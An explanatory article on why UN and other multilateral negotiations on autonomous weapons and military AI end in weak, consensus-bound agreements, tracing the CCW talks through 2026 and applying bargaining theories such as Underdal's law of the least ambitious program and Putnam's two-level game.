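# Why multilateral talks on AI arms control end in weak agreements, and when non-binding measures work

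## What is a lowest-common-denominator outcome, and where is AI arms control negotiated?

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they build, own, sell or use. Some agreements ban a weapon, while others cap its numbers or restrict when it can be used. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument whose legal status they left open, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). Critics often call such results lowest-common-denominator outcomes. The term means an agreement no stronger than the least willing state will accept, because the others cannot go ahead without its consent.

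### The weapons and the disputed phrase

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who activates it may not know which target it will strike, or when or where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A remotely operated drone is not autonomous if a human picks the target and decides to fire. Autonomous weapons do not have to use AI, but most current concern is about those that do.

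Diplomats have worked on a longer description of autonomous weapons. In the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon still counts as autonomous even when a human has set the parameters of its targets or when its use kills nobody. The second point settled an argument over the word "lethal". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the chair kept the word but added a sentence so that it would not exclude weapons that only injure people or wreck objects. On the final day of the talks in September 2026, the chair also stated for the record that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted wording about the purpose of its design (the United Nations transcript of that day is automatic and not an official record). Under a purpose test, a state could exempt a weapon from the rules by declaring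 that it had designed the weapon for something else. The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked states not to narrow the description, because every later provision depends on it (ICRC, 2026).

"Human control" is disputed because governments that accept the phrase mean different things by it. Some mean that a person approves each attack, others that a person can call an attack off, and others that a person chose the type of target and the area some hours earlier. The meaning written into a rule determines which weapons the rule stops, so *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) lists the means of ensuring human control among the main disagreements, alongside the definition itself.

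States also discuss military uses of AI that fall outside this description. The most similar is targeting support, in which software proposes targets and a person decides whether to attack. It raises much the same question about the human role in using force, yet governments handle most of it in separate meetings, as Blanchard and Goussac (2025) point out in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study that draws on confidential interviews with diplomats. The other use is in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders order a nuclear launch. Limits on AI in these systems appear to be gaining support, according to the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, whose account Chesterman (2026) reviews in *Architecture Without an Architect?*.

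### Kinds of text and ways of deciding

A binding instrument, usually a treaty, creates duties under international law for the states that join it. A non-binding measure is a declaration, code, resolution or pledge that states support politically without a legal duty. Chesterman describes international responses to AI so far as overwhelmingly non-binding. States have discussed the full range of options on autonomous weapons for years. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the options delegations have proposed: a treaty, a political declaration, a compilation of existing law with good practices, and no new legal measure at all.

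An agreement's legal status is separate from its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States can conclude a binding treaty that only repeats duties they already have, or make a non-binding political pledge that leads them to give up a weapons programme.

Under consensus, a meeting adopts a decision when no participating state formally objects, so one objection blocks it. Strict unanimity requires every state to say yes. Diplomats make use of this difference, because under consensus a government that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent. Türkiye did something close to this in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said Türkiye would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

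Under majority voting, a minority of unwilling states cannot stop the others from adopting a text. But a treaty adopted this way binds only the states that then choose to join it, and no vote in the UN General Assembly can impose a weapons treaty on a government that stays out.

### Three forms of weak agreement

Suppose that ten states around an inland sea negotiate, by consensus, over patrol boats that open fire without a human order. Nine of them want a ban. The tenth owns a fleet of these boats and would rather have no agreement than give them up, but it would accept a weaker rule. A state's acceptance limit is the strongest rule that it prefers to having no agreement. If the nine insist that all ten join, they have to keep the agreement within the tenth state's limit, which they can do in three ways.

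- **Narrow scope.** The ten ban armed boats under three metres long. Nobody builds armed boats that small.
- **Weak duties.** The text covers every boat, but states "should consider, where appropriate," having an officer approve each shot.
- **Vague wording.** Every boat must remain under "suitable supervision". Nine navies take this to mean an officer who approves each shot, and the tenth takes it to mean an officer who chose the patrol area that morning.

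In each version all ten can sign, and the tenth keeps its fleet as it was.

The real talks contain something like each of these. On scope, one of Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees called a prohibition on "non-existent" autonomous weapons unacceptable, an objection similar to the one in the three-metre boat example. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that some states, among them Russia and the United States, insisted on changes to the September 2026 text. The changes removed references to design and development and narrowed a reference to international law as a whole to international humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and counts the second change as a loss. But a state could also favour the narrower reference because the convention under which the talks take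 place deals with international humanitarian law. The removal of design and development is harder to explain that way, since a rule on use alone leaves states free to build the weapons.

The strength of a duty depends largely on its verb. In the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, states "should" limit the types of target, duration and area of an autonomous weapon's operation, and "should" ensure that someone can deactivate it in time. A stronger verb does not always create a new duty. The same draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which that law already rules out. Türkiye similarly recorded its understanding that "must" in the September text reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations.

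The clearest case of vague wording is the phrase on which states finally agreed, "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had recommended attaching "human" to both nouns. Austria, Italy, Russia and Türkiye did not block the phrase, but they understood control differently. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, again an automatic transcript, records a preparatory meeting held a week after the adoption. Austria's delegate insisted there that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, Italy's spoke of judgment and control that people exercise "directly or indirectly", and Russia's wanted each state to decide the specific forms and methods for itself. Türkiye had already recorded that the phrase does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

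An agreement can be weak without being a lowest-common-denominator outcome. If all ten states in the inland sea example had only ever wanted a telephone line for reporting accidents, an agreement to set one up would be modest, but it would be the one they all preferred. The two kinds of agreement can have identical wording, so telling them apart requires knowing what the other states would have agreed to if the least willing state had not been able to stop them.

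Earlier drafts and statements after adoption give some evidence of that. In the preparatory meeting Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and Panama and Switzerland regretted the loss of elements they considered central. India, by contrast, called the result a strong and carefully balanced foundation. The chair told the meeting that the text was not any single delegation's preferred outcome. That is compatible with its being a lowest-common-denominator text, because a state can accept more restrictions than it would prefer, and such a text only has to stay within what each state will accept. Russia, for example, saw no convincing case for additional restrictions on these weapons and still accepted the report.

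The accusation is older than the 2026 text. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) said that in an earlier report, all states ended up agreeing to a position from the "most regressive States in the room". That phrase comes from a coalition that campaigns for a ban. It is also hard to know what the quieter states want. Blanchard and Goussac found that governments weigh many considerations they rarely voice in the talks. A government that shares an objector's doubts has no need to voice them while another state is objecting.

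### The forums and their rules

The main forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention sets out general terms, and separate binding agreements called protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Since 2017, a CCW body called the Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) has hosted the talks on autonomous weapons. Countries outside the convention, international organisations and campaign groups may attend, but only the parties make decisions. The expert group cannot adopt a treaty. It reports to the parties, who decide what to do next at their annual meetings and at a larger review conference every five years.

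Both bodies work by consensus, so an unwilling state can object to the report and again to whatever should follow from it. It can also object to the mandate, which sets what the group may produce and by when. The mandate for 2024 to 2026 called for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", wording that let supporters and opponents of a treaty join the same talks. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls it a "carefully crafted formula". By September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 70 of the 128 parties in favour of negotiating binding rules, but under consensus a majority is not enough to open those negotiations.

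Diplomats disagree about whether this is a defect. Some told Blanchard and Goussac that a text without open opposition has more legitimacy than one that some states voted against, and many stressed that rules on autonomous weapons need the support of the states most likely to build them. China, India, Russia and the United States all take part in the CCW. Other diplomats said that the consensus rule leads to deadlock. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), one of the organisation's directors accuses some states of "weaponizing" the rule.

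Every member state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, votes on draft resolutions before they go to the full Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, but it can set up treaty negotiations. It can also take up human rights and the risk of escalation, which fit badly into the CCW. In October 2026 the First Committee approved a resolution that the International Committee of the Red Cross, as quoted by A News, described as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Some diplomats Blanchard and Goussac interviewed distrust such numbers because a majority vote can give a false impression of worldwide agreement.

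Outside the UN, states discuss military AI in general at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Governments endorse the closing document individually, so a state that dislikes it can decline to endorse it but cannot veto it. The hosts also decide whom to invite, and they did not invite Russia in 2023 or 2024. In the 2024 document, the Blueprint for Action, participants affirmed that military AI must comply with international law, but on measures to ensure responsible use they committed only to further discussion and dialogue. Organisers who want many signatures have a reason to keep a text mild even when no state can veto it, and Blanchard and Goussac note that political declarations often avoid specifics to hold broad support.

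A single government can also write a declaration itself and then ask other states to sign it. The United States did this with its political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and France did it with the 2025 Paris declaration on human control in AI-enabled weapons. The sponsor controls the initial wording, and states that object do not sign. Only states that endorse the American declaration can attend its follow-up meetings.

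Talks between the United States and China are the smallest forum. With two parties, consensus and unanimity are nearly the same, since nothing happens unless both agree. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in a political statement, not a treaty, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Other countries had no chance to block the statement, and it doesn't commit them to anything.

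## What have the talks on autonomous weapons produced since 2013?

Since 2013, the parties to the CCW have agreed on no binding rules about autonomous weapons. They have agreed on eleven short principles, a longer set of paragraphs finished in September 2026, and a series of mandates for more talks. Much of the argument has been about the verbs in those mandates.

### Mandates and principles, 2013 to 2023

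According to Digital Watch, the 2013 mandate asked only for informal expert talks on questions raised by new technology in this field, and experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016, the parties set up the expert group to take over. A majority of states soon wanted more than discussion, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018). But the 2018 annual meeting ended at five minutes to midnight with an agreement only to continue the next year, with less time and no clear objective.

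In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people must stay responsible for decisions to use them, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. A government could accept both points without changing anything it did. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, which appears to describe the expert group's August 2019 session, Russia and the United States objected to references to human control. Russia also objected to the idea that later work might develop parts of a "normative and operational framework". Both governments have since shifted slightly. The 2023 mandate, as the Government of the Netherlands quotes it, refers to that framework, and in 2026 both accepted a text that includes "control and human judgment".

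By the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, the parties had been debating autonomous weapons for eight years (Kahn, 2021). The Stop Killer Robots campaign wanted a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. The parties instead told the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022) and gave it ten days of meetings in 2022. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* attributes the failure mainly to opposition from Russia and the United States, both of which were investing heavily in these weapons.

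In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called on states to conclude a legal instrument by 2026. The following month the CCW parties also set a 2026 deadline, but only for the expert group to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) called this the lowest common denominator. The coalition also suspected that some governments wanted a long mandate to keep the subject away from the General Assembly, where they have no veto, but it offered no direct evidence of that motive. Norway's delegate later gave the mandate a stronger reading, pointing out at the September 2026 preparatory meeting that states had asked for elements of an instrument, not just elements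 on the subject (United Nations transcript).

### The rolling text

The chair of the expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote the rolling text as a synthesis of what states had proposed in early 2024 and before. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a version from November 2024, revisions to separate parts from March 2025, an update from May, and further versions of the opening part from September. The group had ten days of formal meetings in each of its three years, and the chair also held many informal consultations. He told the preparatory meeting that working on a text had moved delegations from stating political positions towards legal, military and technical detail.

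The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) began by stating that its paragraphs had only provisional consensus, because nothing had reached consensus until everything had. Negotiators like this rule because it lets a delegation concede on one paragraph in the hope of gaining something in another. But it also keeps every paragraph open until the talks end, so a delegation can still strike out a clause it has tolerated for two years.

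### The last day of the expert group

The final session ran until Friday 4 September 2026. The chair opened it by reminding delegates that they had to formulate a set of elements, "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a Reuters report, said that American and Russian opposition had put an agreement in doubt by Friday. The chair then held a short public session, in which he recorded his understanding of the definition and Türkiye recorded its reservations. He ended it by proposing to "stop the clock" and reconvene at half past seven in another room, according to the United Nations transcript.

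In diplomacy, stopping the clock means treating a meeting that runs past its deadline as though the day had not ended. The chair could therefore tell the preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report on 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September.

Most of what is known about the closed-door talks comes from a *Washington Post* article, which NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises. The newspaper drew on documents and three people familiar with the negotiations. It reported that American and Russian diplomats revised the text for roughly fifteen hours with the cameras off. Each side had about ten lawyers, nearly twice the presence of other delegations, and the changes came so fast that they left smaller delegations disoriented. The American and Russian governments did not respond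 to the newspaper's requests for comment.

A week later several delegations said in public what they thought was missing from the report. Together with the newspaper's sources, they named these items:

| Missing provision | Who named it |
|---|---|
| Predictable and reliable operation | The newspaper's sources, Brazil, Cuba, Ireland, Norway |
| Traceability, meaning that people can reconstruct what a weapon did and why | Brazil, Cuba, Ireland, Norway |
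| Ethical considerations | The newspaper's sources, Cuba, Ireland, Panama |
| Human verification of targets that AI has identified | The newspaper's sources |
| Legal review of a weapon after someone modifies it | France, Ireland |
| Human authorisation of major changes to a weapon's mission or targets | Norway |
| Bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people | ICRC |

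The loss of the predictability and reliability requirements is the best documented, since four governments confirmed it on the record. The evidence that a human check on targets was also lost comes from anonymous sources. Norway named the loss of a similar but weaker requirement, that a person authorise changes to a weapon's target settings rather than verify each target before a strike.

The earlier drafts complicate the account of a text heavily cut in one night, because delegations had been arguing over predictability, traceability and reliability for months. In January 2026, participants in an online consultation complained that all three words were missing from the rolling text, according to Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. But Ireland's delegate said that the words were in the chair's draft of 5 June, and Brazil's said that they had been in every previous version. The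 chair may have restored them in the spring, or the January complaint may have been about one particular passage.

The American delegate explained the gaps differently, saying that the group had run out of time. The delegate named two topics that still lacked consensus, the application of existing law to the use of these weapons and the review of modified systems, and wanted both on the next agenda. Norway, which favours a treaty, also said that some measures had not matured in time. Lack of time is a plausible reason for the gap on modified systems, a technical matter that France also wanted experts to study further. It is a less convincing reason for the absence of words that, if Ireland and Brazil are right, were in the draft until the final session.

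The group did agree on a description of autonomous weapons, which the American delegate said had long eluded it, and on a paragraph about control and human judgment. It also called for measures against bias and agreed that people must be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances, which covers part of what "predictable" would have covered. Burkhalter's *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* reported the definition and the basic principles as the main results. The ICRC's delegate valued the statement on accountability but said that the report mostly restated general rules, without the specific guidance that developers and users of these weapons need.

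Delegations disagreed about what structure they had adopted. Many states had wanted a two-tier structure that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. France and Spain told the preparatory meeting that the report contained both tiers, but Cuba regretted that it did not reflect them, and Brazil said the language on prohibitions had become diluted.

The group's only recommendations for next steps were that the review conference endorse the elements, without prejudging later discussions, and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

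### What governments wanted, and why

Seven countries went into the November conference with a proposal to negotiate: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*). They wanted a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a shorter deadline of one year, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Support had been growing. In September 2025, 42 states declared a "need for urgent action", as Creutz (2026) recounts in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*. A year later, Brazil spoke for 47 states and Algeria for the African parties. By Ireland's count, these states made up a majority of the convention's members.

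One of their reasons was urgency, since the technology was already reaching the battlefield. Austria's delegate said another mandate for discussion would not settle the questions the last one had left open. Austria also wanted legal clarity, because without common rules each government would interpret the law in its own way, and the differences would weaken the law.

Russia's delegate, who opposed further restrictions, said at the same meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI. He added that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could significantly reduce harm, and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion.

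The argument that existing law is enough has some merit, even if it partly reflects reluctance to accept new rules. The law already requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to call off attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and to take precautions. These duties apply to anyone who uses a weapon, whatever its technology. If users cannot meet them with an autonomous weapon, using it is already unlawful. On this view, a new treaty would either repeat the law or ban weapons that could be used lawfully. Some of those weapons might spare civilians, because software may identify a target more accurately than a frightened soldier does, and a machine can hold its fire without risking anyone's life.

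More than 100 states replied in November that these weapons raise entirely new problems, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian article that relays the *Guardian*'s reporting. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* stresses one of those problems, the user's uncertainty about the target. The law requires users to distinguish military targets from civilians and to weigh civilian harm in each attack, but they lack some of the facts they need to make these judgments. The law still applies, but two governments can apply it in good faith to the same weapon and disagree about whether its use is lawful, which is the difficulty Austria had in mind.

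The claim about sparing civilians also holds only for systems that recognise targets reliably and behave in the field as they did in tests. A government that makes this claim would seem to have a reason to support a reliability requirement, so it is awkward that the words "predictable" and "reliable" were dropped. A government could answer that existing law already implies reliability, or that nobody has agreed how reliable a system must be. Neither answer explains why the words could not stay in a text that created no legal duties.

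The United States sounded more open than Russia in September. Its delegate asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law to these weapons. In November the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR and Politico reporting cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Israel's delegate said little in September beyond insisting that the group's report did not prejudge what kind of text would follow. Two European diplomats later named Israel among the states that resisted binding rules, along with the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye.

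France and Germany stood in between. In September France said that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work for any mandate with consensus behind it. In November it called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. According to Antena 3, the *Guardian* listed both countries among the opponents of a new binding law. That seems too strong for France, since its hybrid would have contained binding parts.

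Some states worried more about who would join a treaty than about what it would say. Singapore's delegate called a binding instrument the gold standard but said that a premature one would hardly be effective if states with significant capabilities stayed out. India wanted more time for deliberation, asked others to consider countries' different security conditions, and warned against stigmatising new technology.

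China's position is the hardest to determine. In September its delegate asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" without saying whether that meant a mandate to negotiate. China abstained in the General Assembly in October, and the *Guardian* reported that in November it expressed support for or openness to a new protocol. The researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde described its stance as "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. While Russia was objecting, China did not have to show whether it would accept a binding text.

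### The votes in the General Assembly

General Assembly votes give a rough measure of majority opinion. In 2023, 164 states supported its first resolution on autonomous weapons, when only 126 had joined the CCW. The Assembly adopted another, resolution 79/62, in 2024. In 2025 Stop Killer Robots counted 156 states in favour. In October 2026 the figure was 163, with five against and nine abstaining. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers.

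These numbers have stayed within a narrow range, but they do not measure support for a treaty. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, so supporting it committed a state to very little. The 2026 resolution called for negotiations on an instrument, which need not be binding. Of the six states that the European diplomats named as resisting binding rules, only Israel and the United States voted against the 2026 resolution, while the other four supported it or abstained. Human Rights Watch counted 70 CCW parties in favour of negotiating binding rules. That count is probably closer to the number of states that wanted a treaty, although it leaves out countries that have not joined the convention.

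### The November conference, draft by draft

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026 and stalled the same morning. By long practice, observer organisations may speak at CCW meetings. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) had reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to this practice. Russia did object, naming the European Union and civil society groups. Without consensus on who could take part, the conference could not adopt an agenda. Six hours later its president was still looking for a solution, although Russia's representative promised him his country's "full, positive and constructive support".

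Delegates got around the problem by negotiating informally behind closed doors, but this had drawbacks. Countries outside the convention could not take part either, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the president in protest. The parties also never carried out their review of how states were implementing the convention, which the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said she regretted.

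Løvold followed the wording of the draft mandate through the week. By his account, it changed as follows:

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
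| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

On Thursday the alternatives were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. One of them, "consider and formulate", would have repeated the wording of the 2023 mandate. By then delegates had also qualified the purpose of the future text so heavily that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". According to Løvold, Friday afternoon's "framework protocol" puzzled people because the CCW is already a framework.

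On Friday night, the supporters of a treaty gave up the presumption of a protocol, and with it any assurance that the result would be binding. In return, they kept the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". This concession was more important than the last one, which came later. Russia then reportedly objected to those words as well, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow that would let him agree to any negotiations. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the supporters softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

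Løvold's account needs some care because he works for Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the result. Stanciuc, the *Los Angeles Times* and Antena 3 also report that the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument and left open whether it will be binding. Løvold is the main source for the steps leading to that outcome, though the French call for a hybrid document and the German preference for an "international instrument" match the wording he reports for Friday night.

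His headline, which blames Russia and the United States equally, is more doubtful. By his own account, Russia objected to the last two drafts. Diplomats also told the *Guardian* that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates had looked for a statement everyone could accept. The United States did not get its five years either. But it did resist a binding protocol. Because one state's objection was enough to block a draft, the United States did not need to object as well, and nobody outside the room can tell whether it would have accepted the two o'clock draft if Russia had.

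### Two readings of the result

The expert group is also to recommend the instrument's legal nature within its two years, including whether to make it a binding protocol, A News reports. Nakamitsu called the decision a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but said the path to one was "still open; it's not closed". The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference was also pleased, and negotiators told NPR (*Killer robots*, 2026) that the agreement was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work.

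The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It still wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risks, said that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talks while autonomous weapons were enabling atrocities.

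Both sides can find support in the wording of the earlier mandates. The parties told the experts to work on "questions" in 2013, on "possible measures" in 2021 and on "elements of an instrument" in 2023. Now, for the first time, the experts are to produce the instrument itself. This is slow but real progress. Before the conference, Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) had warned against overlooking such steps, arguing that a "ban or bust" idea of success can hide points on which states already agree.

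The verb in the group's mandate has changed much less. In 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus" possible measures, and that mandate ended without any binding rule. An instrument can also be a declaration. To make it a protocol, the parties will need consensus again in 2028, when Russia, the United States or any other party can object, as Russia did this time. Nakamitsu urged countries to start work as early as the following Monday and to aim for the strongest instrument they could get. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to look outside the CCW.

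## Why does consensus bargaining end near the position of the least willing state?

In 1980 the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal, writing about fisheries in the North-East Atlantic, proposed a "law of the least ambitious program". It applies where states can set common rules only if all significant parties agree, and where they consider those rules purely on their own merits. Under these conditions, he wrote, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

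*The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) sets out the three assumptions from which Underdal derived the law. The first is that most international decisions are agreements, so they need the consent of every state they are meant to cover. The second is that governments judge a proposal by its expected consequences, and the third is that each government counts only its own gains and losses. The third assumption fits arms control badly, because a state's security depends on what its rivals have. But a government that also counts its rivals' gains against a proposal will, if anything, accept less.

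In 1998 Underdal added that only "pivotal" states, those an agreement cannot do without, have a real veto. For example, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect even though the United States repudiated it. Under the CCW's consensus rule, every party is formally pivotal. The main military powers are also pivotal in practice, because a rule that didn't bind them would restrain few autonomous weapons.

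### Five states on one scale

Suppose five states negotiate a rule whose strength ranges from 0 (no new rule) to 10 (a full ban). State A wants 1, B wants 4, C wants 6, D wants 8 and E wants 9. Each state's loss equals the distance between the rule's strength and the strength it wants.

If the talks fail, the result is 0, which is one unit from the rule A prefers. A rule of 2 is also one unit away, so A accepts anything up to 2 and blocks anything stronger. By the same reasoning, B accepts anything up to 8, and C, D and E accept every rule on the scale. Consensus therefore cannot produce a rule stronger than 2, although the other four states want at least 4.

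A majority could adopt a rule of 6, because A, B and C would prefer it to anything stronger, and C, D and E would prefer it to anything weaker. A would then probably stay out, since it would lose five units under that rule and one with no rule.

If A's wish were 0, every rule would leave it worse off, so the five could not agree on any rule. Consensus talks end in a weak text if the least willing state wants at least a weak rule, and in no text if it wants none.

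The law sets a ceiling but does not predict exactly where below it the states will settle. Hovi and Sprinz use a similar example to show that the outcome can depend on the order of the proposals. Suppose the chair of the five states proposes 1.8, and everyone knows that a proposal of 1 will follow if it fails. A can block 1.8 and wait for the rule it likes best. If the chair proposes 1 first and 1.8 second, the other four can block 1, knowing that A will accept 1.8 rather than nothing. At the November 2026 conference, the strongest draft came first. That order suits a reluctant state, because a government that expects a weaker draft within hours has good reason to refuse the current one.

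The expert group's session of August 2024 went much the same way. The group discussed four drafts of the description of autonomous weapons in a week, each significantly weaker than the last, according to *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024). Varella was reporting for a campaign group, but Panama's delegate made a similar complaint during the session: the references to "nominal human input" and "human intervention" had disappeared although most of the room supported them. Russia also proposed deleting a paragraph that required the effects of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, because consensus on it was unlikely. Under the consensus rule that prediction was correct, in large part because Russia itself objected.

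Consensus protects whatever is already in place, which is not always the weakest option. At a European Union conference in 1996 and 1997, Britain led a group of governments that wanted to restrict the powers of the European Court of Justice. Changing the treaties required unanimity, so the court kept its powers. Likewise, if the CCW parties adopted a strong protocol, a single state could stop the others from weakening it by amendment, so reluctant governments have a reason to fight hard over the first text.

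States also use consensus more often than their rules require. In a database of environmental agreements that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus made up 47 percent of the formal decision rules but 79 percent of the rules states used in practice.

### What a state expects without an agreement

In the example, A loses one unit if the talks fail, because it wants a rule of 1 and gets none. Real governments compare a proposed rule with a future in which they and their rivals can build what they like. If A expected to gain an extra half unit from that freedom, its acceptance limit would fall from 2 to 1.5. If it expected to gain more than one unit, it would reject even the rule it wants.

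States with strong militaries and advanced AI have seen how well AI can work on the battlefield, and they are cautious about new law or opposed to it, according to Just Security, an online publication on law and security. They would also give up more than other states under the same rule, since a country that can't build autonomous weapons loses almost nothing if they are banned. This helps explain why the states whose participation matters most tend to be the least willing to accept limits. Liu says that geopolitical tension and the interests of the defence industry divide the expert group, and both make freedom from rules more attractive.

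A leading military power might still want a rule if it expected its rivals to catch up, since it would be trading a temporary advantage for their lasting restraint. But it would first have to be willing to bargain with them. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that experts focus on the technical problem of checking compliance, even though the adversaries do not seem open to a deal even in principle.

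### Approval at home

What a state will accept depends largely on people who do not attend the talks. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described negotiation between states as a two-level game. Negotiators look for a text that they can all accept, while each also faces ministries, legislators and interest groups at home, who decide whether the text survives. Putnam called the set of agreements that would gain approval at home a "win-set". An agreement has to fall inside the win-set of every country that joins, so small win-sets make agreement less likely.

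He used "ratification" for any process a government must get through at home, whether or not it involves a vote. The term covers the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties need in the United States, and also the special role the Japanese military had in approving a naval treaty in 1930. An authoritarian government can therefore face the same problem as a democratic one. Suppose a country's foreign ministry would accept a rule of 6 on the scale above, but its defence ministry would accept no more than 3. If both must agree, the country arrives at the talks with a limit of 3, which is already a lowest common denominator.

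The head of the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions in November 2026, which could mean that he faced resistance in Moscow, or simply that his government opposed negotiations and had told him so. Other delegations cannot easily tell which, and negotiators know it. Putnam recounts that at an economic summit in Bonn in 1978, American officials took care to convince the other delegations that domestic politics limited what President Carter could promise on energy, but they also had to show that he could deliver what he did promise.

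Winning approval at home is as important as reaching an agreement abroad, because a government can break its word without meaning to. In what Putnam called involuntary defection, a delegation signs in good faith, but its legislature or army then refuses to accept the agreement. Other states may already have made concessions to win that signature, so the fear of a failed ratification can make them agree to less too.

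### Inspections and military secrets

Suppose state A would accept a fairly strict rule if it could be sure its rivals were obeying it. The rivals could reassure A by opening every base and factory to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspectors would learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also find out how to attack the base.

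In one model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. In each period, the first state can try to build a weapon. The other state finds out if the attempt succeeds and may detect it even if it fails. In either case, discovery ends the deal, along with the rewards for compliance.

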